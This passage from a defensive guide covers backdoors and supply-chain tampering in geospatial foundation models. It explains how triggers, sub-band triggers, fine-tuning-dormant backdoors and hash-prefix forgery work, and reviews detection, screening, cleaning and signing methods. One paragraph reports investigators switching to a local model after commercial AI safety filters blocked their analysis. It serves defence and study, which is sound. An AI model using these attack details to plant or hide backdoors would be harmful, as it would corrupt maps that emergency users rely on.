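If the team plans to map only those 20 valleys, testing on new ones would underestimate the model's accuracy. It should instead hold out the most recent year of images from the same valleys for testing, since it will use the model on future images.

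### Building a local test

The test should copy the way the team will use the model, including the exact weights file, image preparation and final layers.

1. **Hold out whole regions.** Choose places that differ in ways that matter, such as a delta and a mountain valley, and leave a gap between training and test areas. Repeat the test with different regions held out, because one region may be unusually easy.

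2. **Hold out seasons and sensors.** A flood team could train on images from before 2025 and test on the 2025 wet season. If it will switch to radar when clouds block Sentinel-2, it needs a separate radar test. Changing one thing at a time shows what caused a fall in accuracy, and a final test should change everything together.

3. **Use independent labels.** OlmoEarth and TerraMind both used existing map layers in pretraining. If a team takes its test labels from the same layers, a high score may only mean that the model has reproduced those layers, with their mistakes. Field visits or hand-labelled images are better.

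4. **Train a simple baseline.** Give a U-Net the same labels and comparable tuning. For water, a fixed threshold on an infrared band is worth trying as well. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models Against a Supervised Baseline* (2025), a study of alpine habitats, is a good example of a fair comparison. It trained five public models and two U-Nets under one procedure, copied no scores from other papers, and changed the decoder on two models to see whether that affected the ranking. Three runs of each model with different random starts will show how much the scores vary by chance.

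5. **Report rare classes separately.** For each class, give the share of real cases that the model found, the share of its detections that were right, and the number of cases. If the test contains 40 landslides and the model finds 32, it found 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 90%. The true uncertainty is larger if many of the landslides came from one storm.

6. **Set the pass mark in advance.** It should reflect the decision the map will support. Imtiaz and colleagues suggest judging a flood map by whether it can support road closures and evacuations, and an algae model by how often it catches blooms above the official safety limit. The team should use a separate set of images for tuning and run the final test once, since repeated adjustments to raise the score would make it too optimistic.

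Passing such a test is good evidence that a model is accurate under the conditions tested, but the test would not reveal a hidden trigger. If the public encoder beats the U-Net by no more than the usual difference between runs, the team could use the U-Net. It takes less computing power to run on a large area and, because it is trained from scratch, has no downloaded weights to check.

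## Can a user detect or remove a backdoor?

Users can sometimes detect or weaken a backdoor, but no method proved reliable on satellite models in the tests described here. Most of the methods come from research on everyday photographs. Several performed poorly on images with 13 bands, and most failed against a backdoor that appears only after fine-tuning. One specialised tool worked well against that backdoor, but only in models built on OpenAI's CLIP encoder.

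### Why good test accuracy is no evidence

If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no errors on *n* test images is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/*n*. A team that tests 1,000 images and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails on no more than about 0.3% of images.

That conclusion holds only for images like those in the test. None of them carried the trigger, so the failure rate on triggered images could be anything up to 100%. Testing 100,000 ordinary images would lower the bound for ordinary images to 0.003%, but the failure rate on triggered images would still be unknown.

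A test set is unlikely to include the trigger by chance. If an attacker has put it into one in every 100,000 images in an archive, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing an image with the trigger. Even if the sample did contain one, the team would probably miss it, because a model with 95% accuracy makes about 50 ordinary errors in 1,000 images, and one more would not stand out.

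The team could add triggers of its own, such as white squares, but it would have to guess roughly what the attacker used. A square 3 pixels wide fits in 3,844 positions on an image 64 pixels wide. If the image has 13 bands, the attacker can also choose among 8,191 combinations of bands, which makes about 31 million possible triggers of one size and brightness. The team would not need to try them all, because some backdoors also respond to triggers similar to the attacker's. There are far more possible triggers if the attacker uses faint patterns that cover the whole image.

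Examining the weights directly is not guaranteed to reveal a backdoor either. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites a proof by Goldwasser and co-workers that some altered weights are computationally indistinguishable from clean ones, meaning that no practical amount of computing would tell them apart. The proof rules out a practical detector that catches every possible backdoor, but it does not show that real attackers use undetectable ones.

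### What each kind of defence needs

| Approach | What the software does | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger search | Looks for a small pattern that pushes many different images towards one answer | The weights, some ordinary images and usually the list of classes |
| Input screening | Checks each image as it reaches the model | Extra computing for every image, and a plan for flagged ones |
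| Data filtering | Looks for suspicious images or labels before or during training | The training data and control over the training |
| Cleaning | Removes parts of the encoder, retrains it or copies its useful behaviour into a new one | Images the user trusts, computing power and a test of how much accuracy is lost |

Data filtering mainly helps the people who pretrain encoders. *DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for contrastive learning that picks out poisoned samples during training, uses them to fine-tune the backdoor out of the model, and then continues training on the rest. The paper reports good protection with little loss of accuracy, and argues that this approach avoids having to repair a finished model, which is difficult and resource-intensive. Someone who downloads a finished encoder is too late to filter its pretraining data, but can still filter their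 own labelled images, as can a team that trains a small network from scratch.

Checking a sample of the images by hand is unlikely to reveal poisoned ones. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, cite an experiment in which 300 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor through a dataset of 3 million captioned images. At that rate of 0.01%, a person who checked 1,000 random examples would have less than a 10% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

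### How a trigger search works

Neural Cleanse is the best-known trigger search. It assumes that the attacker makes a triggered image *x*′ from an ordinary image *x* by

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *m*Δ,

where Δ is the pattern and the mask *m* marks which pixels the pattern replaces. For each class, the software looks for a pattern and the smallest mask that push nearly all images into that class. Turning any scene into a "river" should normally require changing a large part of the image. If a few pixels are enough for "river" but not for any other class, the software reports "river" as the likely target of a backdoor.

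This search doesn't apply directly to an encoder, which has no classes. A later method, DECREE, looks for a small pattern that makes the features of different images alike. It can detect a backdoor in an encoder without recovering the trigger well enough to remove the backdoor.

Both methods treat an unusually small trigger as the sign of a backdoor, so they are less likely to detect an attack that uses a faint pattern spread over the whole image.

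### Screening images as they arrive

*BackdoorIDS* divides each incoming image into 256 patches and covers them one at a time in random order. The encoder computes features for the original image and for each partly covered version until three quarters of the patches are covered.

An ordinary image's features should change gradually as the software covers more of the image. A trigger dominates the features, so they change very little while the software covers other parts of a triggered image, then jump once it has covered enough of the trigger to disable it. The software measures how far apart the first five sets of features are, multiplies that distance by a fixed factor, and uses the result to group the whole sequence. If it finds more than one group, it flags the image.

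The table gives results against four attacks, one of which was tested on two types of encoder. In each test, 5% of the images carried a trigger. In the last two columns, every flagged ordinary image counts as an error because the user would get no answer for it.

| Attack | Triggered images caught | Ordinary images flagged | Clean accuracy without screening | Clean accuracy with screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
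| BadEncoder | 95.8% | 17.4% | 79.1% | 65.7% |
| Drupe | 82.8% | 19.2% | 75.0% | 56.0% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% | 61.4% | 46.9% |
| BadVision | 97.0% | 23.8% | – | – |

BadVision attacks a model that writes captions, so it has no accuracy figure. The weaker result against Drupe is less serious than it looks, since about half of the triggers that went undetected didn't work. An older screening method, DeDe, caught 89% of the triggered images in the BadEncoder test but only 7% in the BadVision test, with a similar or higher rate of false alarms.

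False alarms are the main obstacle to using this detection method for mapping. At the false-alarm rate for the vision transformer, the method would flag about 2,600 of every 10,000 tiles that contain no trigger. A flood team would have to check those tiles by hand during the flood or leave large gaps in the map.

A team can reduce false alarms by raising the multiplying factor. In *BackdoorIDS*'s tests, initial increases cut false alarms sharply and reduced detection only slightly. The team could choose a factor that flags only 1% of its own trusted images. To measure how many triggers it would then miss, it would have to plant a known backdoor in a copy of the encoder and try to detect it.

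Image compression can also defeat the screening. With the vision transformer, detection collapsed when the JPEG quality setting fell below 40 out of 100. This would matter little for archives that store exact pixel values, but more for drone photographs sent from phones. Screening took about 0.2 seconds per image for this encoder, or a little over two days for a million tiles on one graphics processor.

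All of these tests used everyday photographs, and the results might differ for satellite tiles. If the software covers the only small clearing in a forest tile, the model's output could change abruptly, as it would if the software had covered a trigger. Prithvi might respond differently from other models because its makers pretrained it on images with hidden patches.

### Using a second model as a check

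Another way to screen is to compare the suspect model's output with that of an unrelated model. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, which uses a general image-and-language model such as CLIP for this comparison. If the suspect model's label is implausible enough according to CLIP, PRISM replaces it with CLIP's label. PRISM adjusts the threshold for doing so as images arrive and needs no labelled data.

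On the CIFAR-10 photographs, PRISM cut the average success rate of 11 attacks from 96.4% to 0.8% and slightly raised accuracy on ordinary images. The best of eight other defences reduced the success rate to 14.3%. PRISM also worked on photographs of house numbers, where CLIP alone was right only 13% of the time. None of the three attacks tested there succeeded more than 2% of the time. PRISM can work even when CLIP is inaccurate because it overrides the suspect model only when that model's disagreement with CLIP is unusually large.

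The check fails if both models have the same backdoor. When Xu, Yang and colleagues gave CLIP the same trigger and target class as the suspect model, the attack succeeded every time, but a backdoor with a different trigger or target did almost no harm. Attackers would rarely manage to corrupt two separate models in the same way, but a remote sensing team could create the same problem by accident if it fine-tunes a tampered copy of CLIP and then uses that same copy as the check. The two models may then agree on the wrong answer.

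PRISM's 17 test datasets contained no satellite images. CLIP takes only red, green and blue channels, so it would be poor at recognizing a flood that is visible mainly in infrared. The published version of PRISM also checks only one label per image, but a flood map has a label for every pixel.

### Cleaning the encoder

The simplest way to clean an encoder is to fine-tune it on trusted images. Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on ordinary images, since some of them may respond only to the trigger. Distillation trains a new encoder to imitate the old one on ordinary images. The trigger never appears during this training, so the new encoder has less opportunity to learn the response to it.

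Distillation was only partly successful in early tests. In the 2024 study, Han, Song and colleagues used it to cut the average success rate of two attacks from 80.9% to 27.5%, but accuracy dropped by 6.35%. They chose distillation because trigger searches usually need labels, which encoders lack, and because harmful neurons are hard to find among hundreds of millions of parameters.

Several of the same researchers then developed a stronger version called MIMIC, which Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, describe. The student starts with random weights, so it inherits none of the teacher's. To decide which of the teacher's layers to imitate most closely, the method estimates the mutual information between each layer's output *X* and the final features *Z*:

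*I*(*X*; *Z*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Z*)

Here *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X*, and *H*(*X* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains once *Z* is known. On ordinary images, the last layers share the most information with the final features, so the student learns to match those layers' attention (the parts of the image they respond to most). This step matters because the attack still succeeded 69% of the time when the student copied only the teacher's final features.

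The table compares MIMIC with other ways to clean an encoder that contains the BadEncoder backdoor. The figures are averages over six combinations of pretraining dataset and task. Each method had 2,000 clean images.

| Method | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 76.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 17.5% | 68.2% |
| Pruning and fine-tuning | 21.0% | 69.6% |
| Unlearning the trigger that DECREE finds | 78.1% | 68.7% |
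| MEDIC, an earlier distillation method | 14.0% | 65.8% |
| MIMIC | 8.1% | 76.8% |

Much of the remaining 8.1% may be ordinary error. MIMIC also worked against an attacker who knew about it and tried to make the backdoor resemble useful knowledge. That attempt lowered the attack's own success rate to 33%, and MIMIC reduced it further to 12%.

Accuracy rose by about 7 points on house numbers but fell by 2 to 4 points on the other tasks, so the average accuracy figure doesn't show these modest losses. A user who doesn't know whether an encoder has a backdoor also needs to know how much cleaning harms a sound one. Han, Sun and colleagues report results for clean encoders, but on all three tasks the final accuracy matches that of the backdoored encoder to two decimal places. Separate experiments are very unlikely to agree so exactly, so I would treat these results as unconfirmed.

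MIMIC's tests used a small network and photographs no more than 96 pixels wide. The 2,000 clean images were 4% of one pretraining dataset, and the same share of Prithvi's pretraining data would be 168,000 samples. If cleaning also takes 4% of the computing time used for pretraining, cleaning the 300-million-parameter Prithvi would take about 840 hours, or five weeks, on one graphics processor.

A user who can get trustworthy pretraining data from Prithvi's makers can usually get the original weights too, and downloading them is much easier than cleaning a suspicious copy. Cleaning makes more sense if the user suspects that poisoned images corrupted the original model.

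### Tests on satellite and aerial images

The most direct evidence on extra bands comes from *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2024). Islam, Wu and colleagues planted backdoors in classifiers for the 13-band version of EuroSAT by putting a bright square in the corner of 10% of the training images and labelling those images "river". They tried eight defences, including Neural Cleanse, four other trigger searches, and methods for screening, filtering and pruning. All eight had difficulty detecting or removing the backdoor when the square was in every band.

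In a second attack, Islam and colleagues put the square in only the six bands that they found mattered most when a clean model recognised rivers. These included red, green, blue and a band that detects high cloud. None of the eight defences stopped this attack. They point out that Neural Cleanse and similar methods search for a trigger in all the bands, which is where triggers in photographs usually are. A search could use a separate mask for each band, but it could then find many more harmless patterns that look like triggers.

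The attacker in these experiments trained the whole classifier, as a dishonest contractor might. A tampered encoder that the user later fine-tunes could be easier or harder to detect. Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that a defence developed for photographs will work on Sentinel-2 images.

*Backdoor Defense for Remote Sensing Scene Classification Model Via Distributed Contrastive Learning* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence for remote sensing models that give each scene a single label. For models that label every pixel, *Robust Feature-Guided Generative Adversarial Network for Aerial Image Semantic Segmentation* combines information about edges and overall layout with a network that generates benign versions of images. Its tests used two sets of drone images. Neither defence addresses a geospatial foundation model that somebody tampered with before the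 user downloaded it.

### Backdoors that appear only after fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues tested seven defences against their own backdoor, which stays hidden until the user fine-tunes the encoder. Most of the tests used ResNet-50 and the RESISC aerial scenes.

The two trigger searches, DECREE and Neural Cleanse, found almost nothing. DECREE flagged none of the five tampered encoders before or after fine-tuning. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five after fine-tuning, but the attacker's target was not among the five classes it found most suspicious. DeDe, the screening method, rejected 79% to 89% of ordinary images and was little better than chance at distinguishing them from triggered ones.

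Cleaning seemed to work until the model was fine-tuned further on clean images. The table shows the attack's success rate immediately after cleaning and after this fine-tuning. Without cleaning, the rate after fine-tuning was 87%. This version of MIMIC used a reference encoder, either one known to be clean or a pruned copy of the suspect one.

| Cleaning method | When the user applied it | Immediately after | After further fine-tuning |
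|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Before fine-tuning | 0.2% | 60% |
| Fine-Pruning | After fine-tuning | 20% | 48% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Before fine-tuning | 0.3% | 20% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | Before fine-tuning | 3.8% | 47% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | After fine-tuning | 0.3% | 7% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | After fine-tuning | 2.9% | 25% |

The low rates immediately after cleaning are weak evidence that cleaning worked on encoders that the user has not yet fine-tuned, because the backdoor was already dormant in them. Pruning a fine-tuned model weakened the backdoor but reduced clean accuracy from 93% to 62%. Further training restored the model's accuracy, but also much of the backdoor. A mapping team that retrains its model every year could bring back a backdoor it thought it had removed.

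MIMIC did best with a clean reference encoder, but a user who has one could build on it instead. Another method, MARTINI, reconstructs triggers and retrains the model to resist them. After further fine-tuning, the attack still succeeded 81.5% of the time.

CLIP-Inspector was the exception. It searches for a trigger using images unrelated to the user's task, then uses the trigger it finds to repair the model. It flagged all five tampered CLIP models and cut the attack's success rate to 2.2%, with 95% accuracy on clean images. Because the sample was only five models, the true detection rate could be as low as about 55% at the 95% confidence level. The tool works only on CLIP, so someone would need to develop an equivalent for Prithvi or OlmoEarth.

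### Backdoors in the model's structure

Retraining cannot remove a backdoor that is part of the model's structure. An attacker can add a hidden branch to the model's calculations. The branch does nothing until the trigger appears, and then it overrides the normal answer. Childress and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced all of a model's weights with random numbers and retrained it on clean ImageNet photographs. The structural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary backdoor in the weights worked less than 2% of the time.

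People often miss these branches. In a user study that Childress and colleagues cite, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed one. Automatic scanners have flagged suspicious branches in public models, although no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger them.

As with malicious code, users can avoid most of this risk by loading only the weights into a trusted library's version of the encoder. This does not work for formats such as ONNX, which store the structure together with the weights, and it does not protect against a backdoor in the weights.

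### Why most flagged models would be clean

Even a much better detector would mostly flag clean models if tampering is rare. Suppose that one public model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 95% of the tampered models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. Among a million models, it would catch 95 of the 100 tampered ones and wrongly flag 49,995 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
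|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |

The detector flags about 500 clean models for each tampered one that exists. A flagged model has only about a 0.2% chance of having been tampered with, so a flag alone would be a poor reason to accuse an uploader. If a model passes, the chance that it has been tampered with falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 190,000.

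The rate of one in 10,000 is invented, because nobody has measured how many public encoders contain backdoors. A user may also have reason to think a particular file is riskier than average. If the chance of tampering was already 1 in 100, perhaps because a stranger uploaded an altered copy of a well-known model, a flag raises it to about 16%. If it was 1 in 10, a flag raises it to 68%.

Running a second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two flags would then raise the chance that the model has a backdoor from 1 in 10,000 to about 3.5%. But two trigger searches that both look for small patterns would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second flag would raise the chance by less.

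False alarms are a much bigger problem for a model hub than for a single user. A hub that scanned 3.3 million models with this detector would have to investigate about 165,000 clean ones. A team that checks one clean encoder has a 5% chance of rejecting it needlessly, and can then try another with similar accuracy. Switching may take a few days of fine-tuning, a reasonable delay if a hidden error could send an evacuation route through floodwater.

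## Checks to make before deployment

The table lists ten checks for a team that wants to use a public encoder, in the order to do them. More than half take a day or less. Quick checks come first, so that the team can reject a bad candidate before spending weeks labelling images. The hash check comes before loading the file because loading it can run an attacker's code. The times are rough estimates for one person who knows the tools.

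| Check | Cost | What it establishes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the publisher | 15 minutes | The account belongs to the organisation named on the page | A stolen account |
| 2. Fix the exact version | 5 minutes | Every machine loads the same files | Faults in that version |
| 3. Compare the full hash | 5 to 30 minutes | The file matches the one the publisher hashed | Changes made before the publisher hashed it |
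| 4. Verify a signature, if there is one | 30 minutes | The holder of a particular key signed these files | A stolen key, or a model that was bad when signed |
| 5. Load in isolation, without repository code | Half a day | The weights load without the uploader's code | Backdoors in the weights, unknown flaws in the library |
| 6. Record all components | Half a day | Which systems to fix when a component proves faulty | Components the publisher did not disclose |
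| 7. Trace the licences | 1 to 3 days | The declared terms allow the planned use | Undeclared sources, unsettled law |
| 8. Test locally | 1 to 4 weeks | Accuracy in the places and seasons tested | Triggers, untested conditions |
| 9. Test for backdoors, if the stakes are high | Days to weeks | Whether some known kinds of backdoor are present | New kinds, and most that appear only after fine-tuning |
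| 10. Keep a replacement ready | A week, then a yearly drill | The service can continue without the model | Faults that both models share |

### Publisher and version

The safest way to find a model is to follow the link to the hub from the publisher's own website or paper. Searching the hub by name can lead to an unofficial copy such as *PrithviFlood*, and a high download count does not show that a model is official, because attackers can inflate it.

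Hugging Face stores each version of a repository as a commit with a 40-digit hexadecimal identifier. A script that requests `main` gets the newest version, while a script that gives the commit identifier always gets the same one. An older TorchGeo release requests its Sentinel-2 weights from `main`, so users of that release depend on the file staying unchanged.

A model's name is not enough to identify a version. TorchGeo's repository *resnet50_sentinel2_rgb_seco* has held weights for one encoder under two file names, ending in `d2ade542` and `018bf397`. Those digits come from the files' hashes, so the contents differ, though perhaps only in format. Someone trying to repeat a study that named only the encoder would not know which file to use.

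### How a hash works

SHA-256, the usual hash function, turns a file into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A laptop can hash a 300-million-parameter encoder, which takes up about 1.2 gigabytes, in a few seconds.

Some PyTorch files have only the first eight digits of the hash in their names. For example, one file in TorchGeo's *resnet50_sentinel2_all_moco* ends in `df8b932e.pth`. This is ample protection against an interrupted download, because eight digits hold 32 bits and a file damaged by accident has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching.

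Checking only the first eight of the 64 digits in a weight file's hash is poor protection against an attacker, who can alter the weights, then keep changing a few unimportant bytes and recomputing the hash until those eight digits match. This should take about 4.3 billion tries. If the unimportant bytes are near the end of the file, the attacker can reuse the hash computation for everything before them and redo only the last block or two. A graphics processor can make billions of such tries per second, so the search would take seconds. Matching all 64 digits would take about 2²⁵⁶ tries, or some 10⁵⁹ years at 10 billion tries per second.

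A dishonest uploader has an even easier task because they can prepare both files. If they make 65,536 harmless variants of a model and 65,536 variants with a backdoor, there are 2³² pairs of one harmless and one backdoored file, and about a 63% chance that the hashes in at least one pair share their first eight digits. The uploader could then show the harmless file to reviewers and give the other to users. To match the full hash, they would need about 2¹²⁸ variants of each.

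According to PyTorch's documentation page *model zoo*, the download function checks a file's hash digits only if the user turns on the `check_hash` option, which is off by default.

The team also needs a trustworthy hash to compare with its own. Hugging Face displays the SHA-256 hash of each large file, but an intruder who could replace the file might be able to change the displayed hash too. The team can get better evidence by obtaining the hash from the publisher's website, from the developers by email, or from a colleague who downloaded the file last year. If the team can't find a second source, it should still record the hash it computed so that it can detect any later change to the file.

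Datasets need the same treatment, especially those that link to images on other people's websites. The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued *AI Data Security* in May 2025 jointly with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It warns that anyone can buy an expired web domain and replace the images that a dataset links to. Buying enough domains to poison one large collection of captioned images could cost as little as $60. The agencies recommend that dataset makers publish a hash for every image and that users discard any image that doesn't match its hash.

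Hashes don't help if the data was already bad when the hash was computed, because the hash will still match. The same advice describes attackers who edit Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot includes the false text before anyone corrects it. It cites an estimate that they could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. OpenStreetMap, which supplied part of OlmoEarth's pretraining data, is also open to public editing and might have a similar weakness.

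### Signatures

With hashes alone, the user needs a trustworthy copy of the hash for every new version. With digital signatures, the user needs a trustworthy copy of only one key, the publisher's public key. The publisher keeps a matching private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from each file. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the file, and nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the private key.

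The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 and a specification that June. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The software computes a hash for every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list. The user's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature. This reveals a change to any listed file, including weights, configuration files and Python code. The specification left details of the training data for later, so a valid signature does not show what the model learned from.

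The user has to know whose signature to expect, because anyone can sign a fake copy of Prithvi with their own key and produce a valid signature. Sigstore, a free signing service that OpenSSF's software can use, ties each signature to the signer's login instead of a long-lived key. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore includes the signer's expected identity and the login provider. Sigstore also records signatures in a public log, where a publisher can look for signatures that someone else made under its identity.

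Signing has started to spread among general model hubs. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Its instructions tell users to download NVIDIA's public certificate from the same service that supplies the models, so an intruder who controlled that service might be able to replace both. Saving the certificate early and comparing it with a copy from elsewhere would reduce that risk. HiddenLayer, which helped write the specification, says Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. The signing software is still at an early stage and may change; its developers labelled the October 2025 release, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), as alpha.

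There is little evidence that publishers of geospatial models sign them. In May 2025, TorchGeo's ResNet-50 repository contained two weights files, a short description and a settings file, but no signature. Users of Prithvi, TerraMind, OlmoEarth or Clay should look for a signature in the file list of the exact version they want, since a publisher can add one at any time. If there isn't one, they can ask the developers for the full hash.

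Hugging Face marks some commits as "verified" or "unverified". The commit that added one set of Satlas weights to TorchGeo's *satlas* repository was marked "unverified" in 2024. This may only mean that the uploader had not registered a signing key, so it is a reason to ask for a hash of the weights rather than a sign of tampering.

A signature on the weights does not show which model produced a finished map. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing every stage from the training data to each output. Such a system would have let readers of NASA's Charlotte flood map confirm which version of Prithvi made it. The proposal was one person's draft, submitted to an internet standards body with an expiry date of 2 October 2026, so it is too early to plan around it.

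### Loading the file in isolation

A matching hash doesn't make a file safe to open, because the publisher's original could contain malware. The team should first load the model on a separate machine that has no passwords, no access to the image archive and no internet connection. A container, which separates a program from the rest of the computer, takes less work to set up but gives weaker protection.

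If the weights come as a pickle file, Hugging Face lists the Python functions the file calls. For TorchGeo's *resnet18_sentinel2_all_moco*, the list has four entries, which create arrays of numbers and put them in a dictionary. A system command or a network function in that list would be a reason to delete the file. A clean list gives only modest reassurance, since attackers have evaded the site's scanners before.

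The team can then load the file with PyTorch's `weights_only` option, which the documentation recommends for untrusted sources. Setting the option explicitly is safer than relying on the default, which varies between versions. TerraTorch or TorchGeo should supply the encoder code, so `trust_remote_code` can stay off. If the model gives sensible features for a few known images, the team can save the weights as a safetensors file, hash it, and copy only that file to the production system. Its hash will differ from the original file's, so the team needs to record both.

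### Component lists

Software companies keep a software bill of materials, a list of the packages in each product. When someone finds a flaw in a package, the company can look up which products use that package. A mapping agency with such a list could have found within minutes which of its websites ran TorchGeo 0.4 to 0.6.0, the versions with the `eval` flaw.

In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a suggested minimum list of information to record about an AI system (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). Its entries fall into seven clusters, which cover the list itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The model entries include the model's producer, version, hash, licence and the earlier model it came from. The system entries include how the software prepares its inputs, which matters a great deal in remote sensing.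 For instance, a record of how Clay rescaled its pixel values might have helped users trace the fault in its embeddings.

The G7 list is voluntary. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the drafters consider a component list "not sufficient" on its own and want organisations to connect it to tools that look for known flaws.

Software can create these lists automatically, but it can only copy what publishers disclose. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. About 73% of the lists included a licence, and 39% named a dataset. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 69.

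Even 54 is somewhat generous, because every model received the full 20 points for required fields, such as the list's own serial number, which the software fills in itself. Fields that describe the model's training, limitations and evaluation were only 20% complete on average. The score also counts a field as complete even if its entry is false. A team should therefore use the automatic list as a first draft and add what it knows: the sensor, the bands, the image-processing version, the source of its labels, and every library with its version number.

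### Watermarks that break when a model changes

A user can't compute the hash of a model that runs on somebody else's server. *Sensitive Object Trigger-Based Fragile Watermarking for Integrity Verification* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for this situation that works on models that find objects in aerial images.

A fragile watermark can help a user check whether a model on a server has been altered. It uses test images containing artificial objects that the original model only just recognises. Even a small change to the weights tends to make the model miss these objects, so the user sends the images to the server and checks whether the model still recognises them. The watermark is called fragile because it is meant to fail when the model is changed.

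Xu, Wang and colleagues tested six detectors on three collections of images. Every original model scored 100%, which appears to be the share of artificial objects recognised. The table gives the range of scores after two kinds of change.

| Images | After a backdoor attack | After conversion to 16-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| NWPU VHR-10 | 0% to 10% | 0% to 20% |
| RSOD24 | 0% to 25% | 0% to 37.5% |
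| LEVIR | 0% to 50% | 0% to 33.3% |

Every backdoor lowered the score by at least half, so the check detected all of them. But 16-bit conversion, a routine way to make a model smaller and faster, lowered the score just as much. A low score therefore shows that somebody changed the model, but not why. The tests were also small, probably using about 20, 8 and 6 artificial objects, because the scores move in steps of 5, 12.5 and 16.7 points.

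For a downloaded file, a hash takes less work than the watermark and detects every change. The watermark is more useful to an agency that buys ship detections from an online service and wants to know whether the supplier has changed the model since the agency tested it. Someone has to prepare the test images from the original model, and the watermark can't reveal a backdoor that was already in that model.

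### A flood agency adopts a public encoder

Suppose a national civil protection agency wants flood maps within three hours of each satellite pass. It has 126 labelled images of past floods and one engineer. The engineer chooses TerraMind because it accepts both radar and optical images, and cloud often blocks the optical view during floods.

In the first week, the engineer follows the link from the European Space Agency's website to the official Hugging Face page and records the commit identifier. They compute the full hash, compare it with the one on the page and email IBM to confirm it. If they find no signature, they note that in the agency's records. They then load the weights on an isolated computer using TerraTorch's own code, convert them to safetensors and write the component list.

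The licence trace takes two days, mostly spent on the sources of TerraMesh. IBM's permissive terms let the army use the maps in rescues.

In weeks two to five, the engineer fine-tunes TerraMind and trains a U-Net from scratch on the same labels. The test uses two river basins and one wet season that neither model has seen. The agency decides in advance that a model must find at least 90% of flooded road sections. TerraMind finds 93% and the U-Net 90%. Both pass, but the test is small, so the gap could be due to chance.

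**Backdoor tests.** The engineer has good reason to think the file is genuine, so a warning from an imperfect detector would probably be a false alarm. Running the U-Net alongside TerraMind is a better use of the time, because a trigger planted in TerraMind's weights probably wouldn't affect a network that never used them. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026, recommends comparing several models for this reason, but notes that this may be too much work for lower-risk uses.

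In a flood, the agency might map 10,000 tiles. If the models clearly disagree on 4% of them, analysts have 400 tiles to check. At a minute per tile, three people would need about two and a quarter hours, which is most of the three-hour target, so they should start with tiles that contain main roads.

The agency could also treat a section of road as flooded if either map shows water on it. It would then miss only the flooded sections that both models miss, but it would close more dry roads.

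Comparing two models' outputs doesn't help if an attacker has erased the water from the image itself, because both models process the same image. River gauges, emergency calls and images from a different satellite are better checks for this kind of tampering.

The U-Net is also the agency's fallback. The engineer keeps both models, all the software, the labels and the test set on the agency's own servers, with a second copy in another city. Before each wet season, staff disconnect the system from the internet and map an old flood using only the U-Net. Staff may find, for example, that a script still tries to download a file from Hugging Face.

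During the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI services, but the services' safety filters blocked the material. The investigators switched to an open model on their own machines, and now advise others to have one tested and ready before an incident. A flood agency that depends on an online service could likewise lose access to it during a flood.

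The agency also needs a rule for when to switch to the U-Net. The NSA advises that a slow decline in performance usually comes from changing data, while an abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This distinction is less reliable for satellite images, because a change in the space agency's processing could also alter the results overnight. If disagreement between the models jumps from 4% to 15%, the agency should send more tiles to analysts straight away. It should switch once they confirm that TerraMind is at fault, and look for the cause afterwards.

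**Updates.** When IBM releases a new version, the engineer keeps the old one in service until the new one passes the same checks. NCSC-NZ recommends keeping a register of approved versions and warns that tampered reference data makes a comparison useless. The engineer therefore also stores a hash of the test set.

The process takes about six weeks. Most of that time goes to labelling, training and testing, which the agency would have to do even if nobody attacked a model.

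### A student project and a defence user

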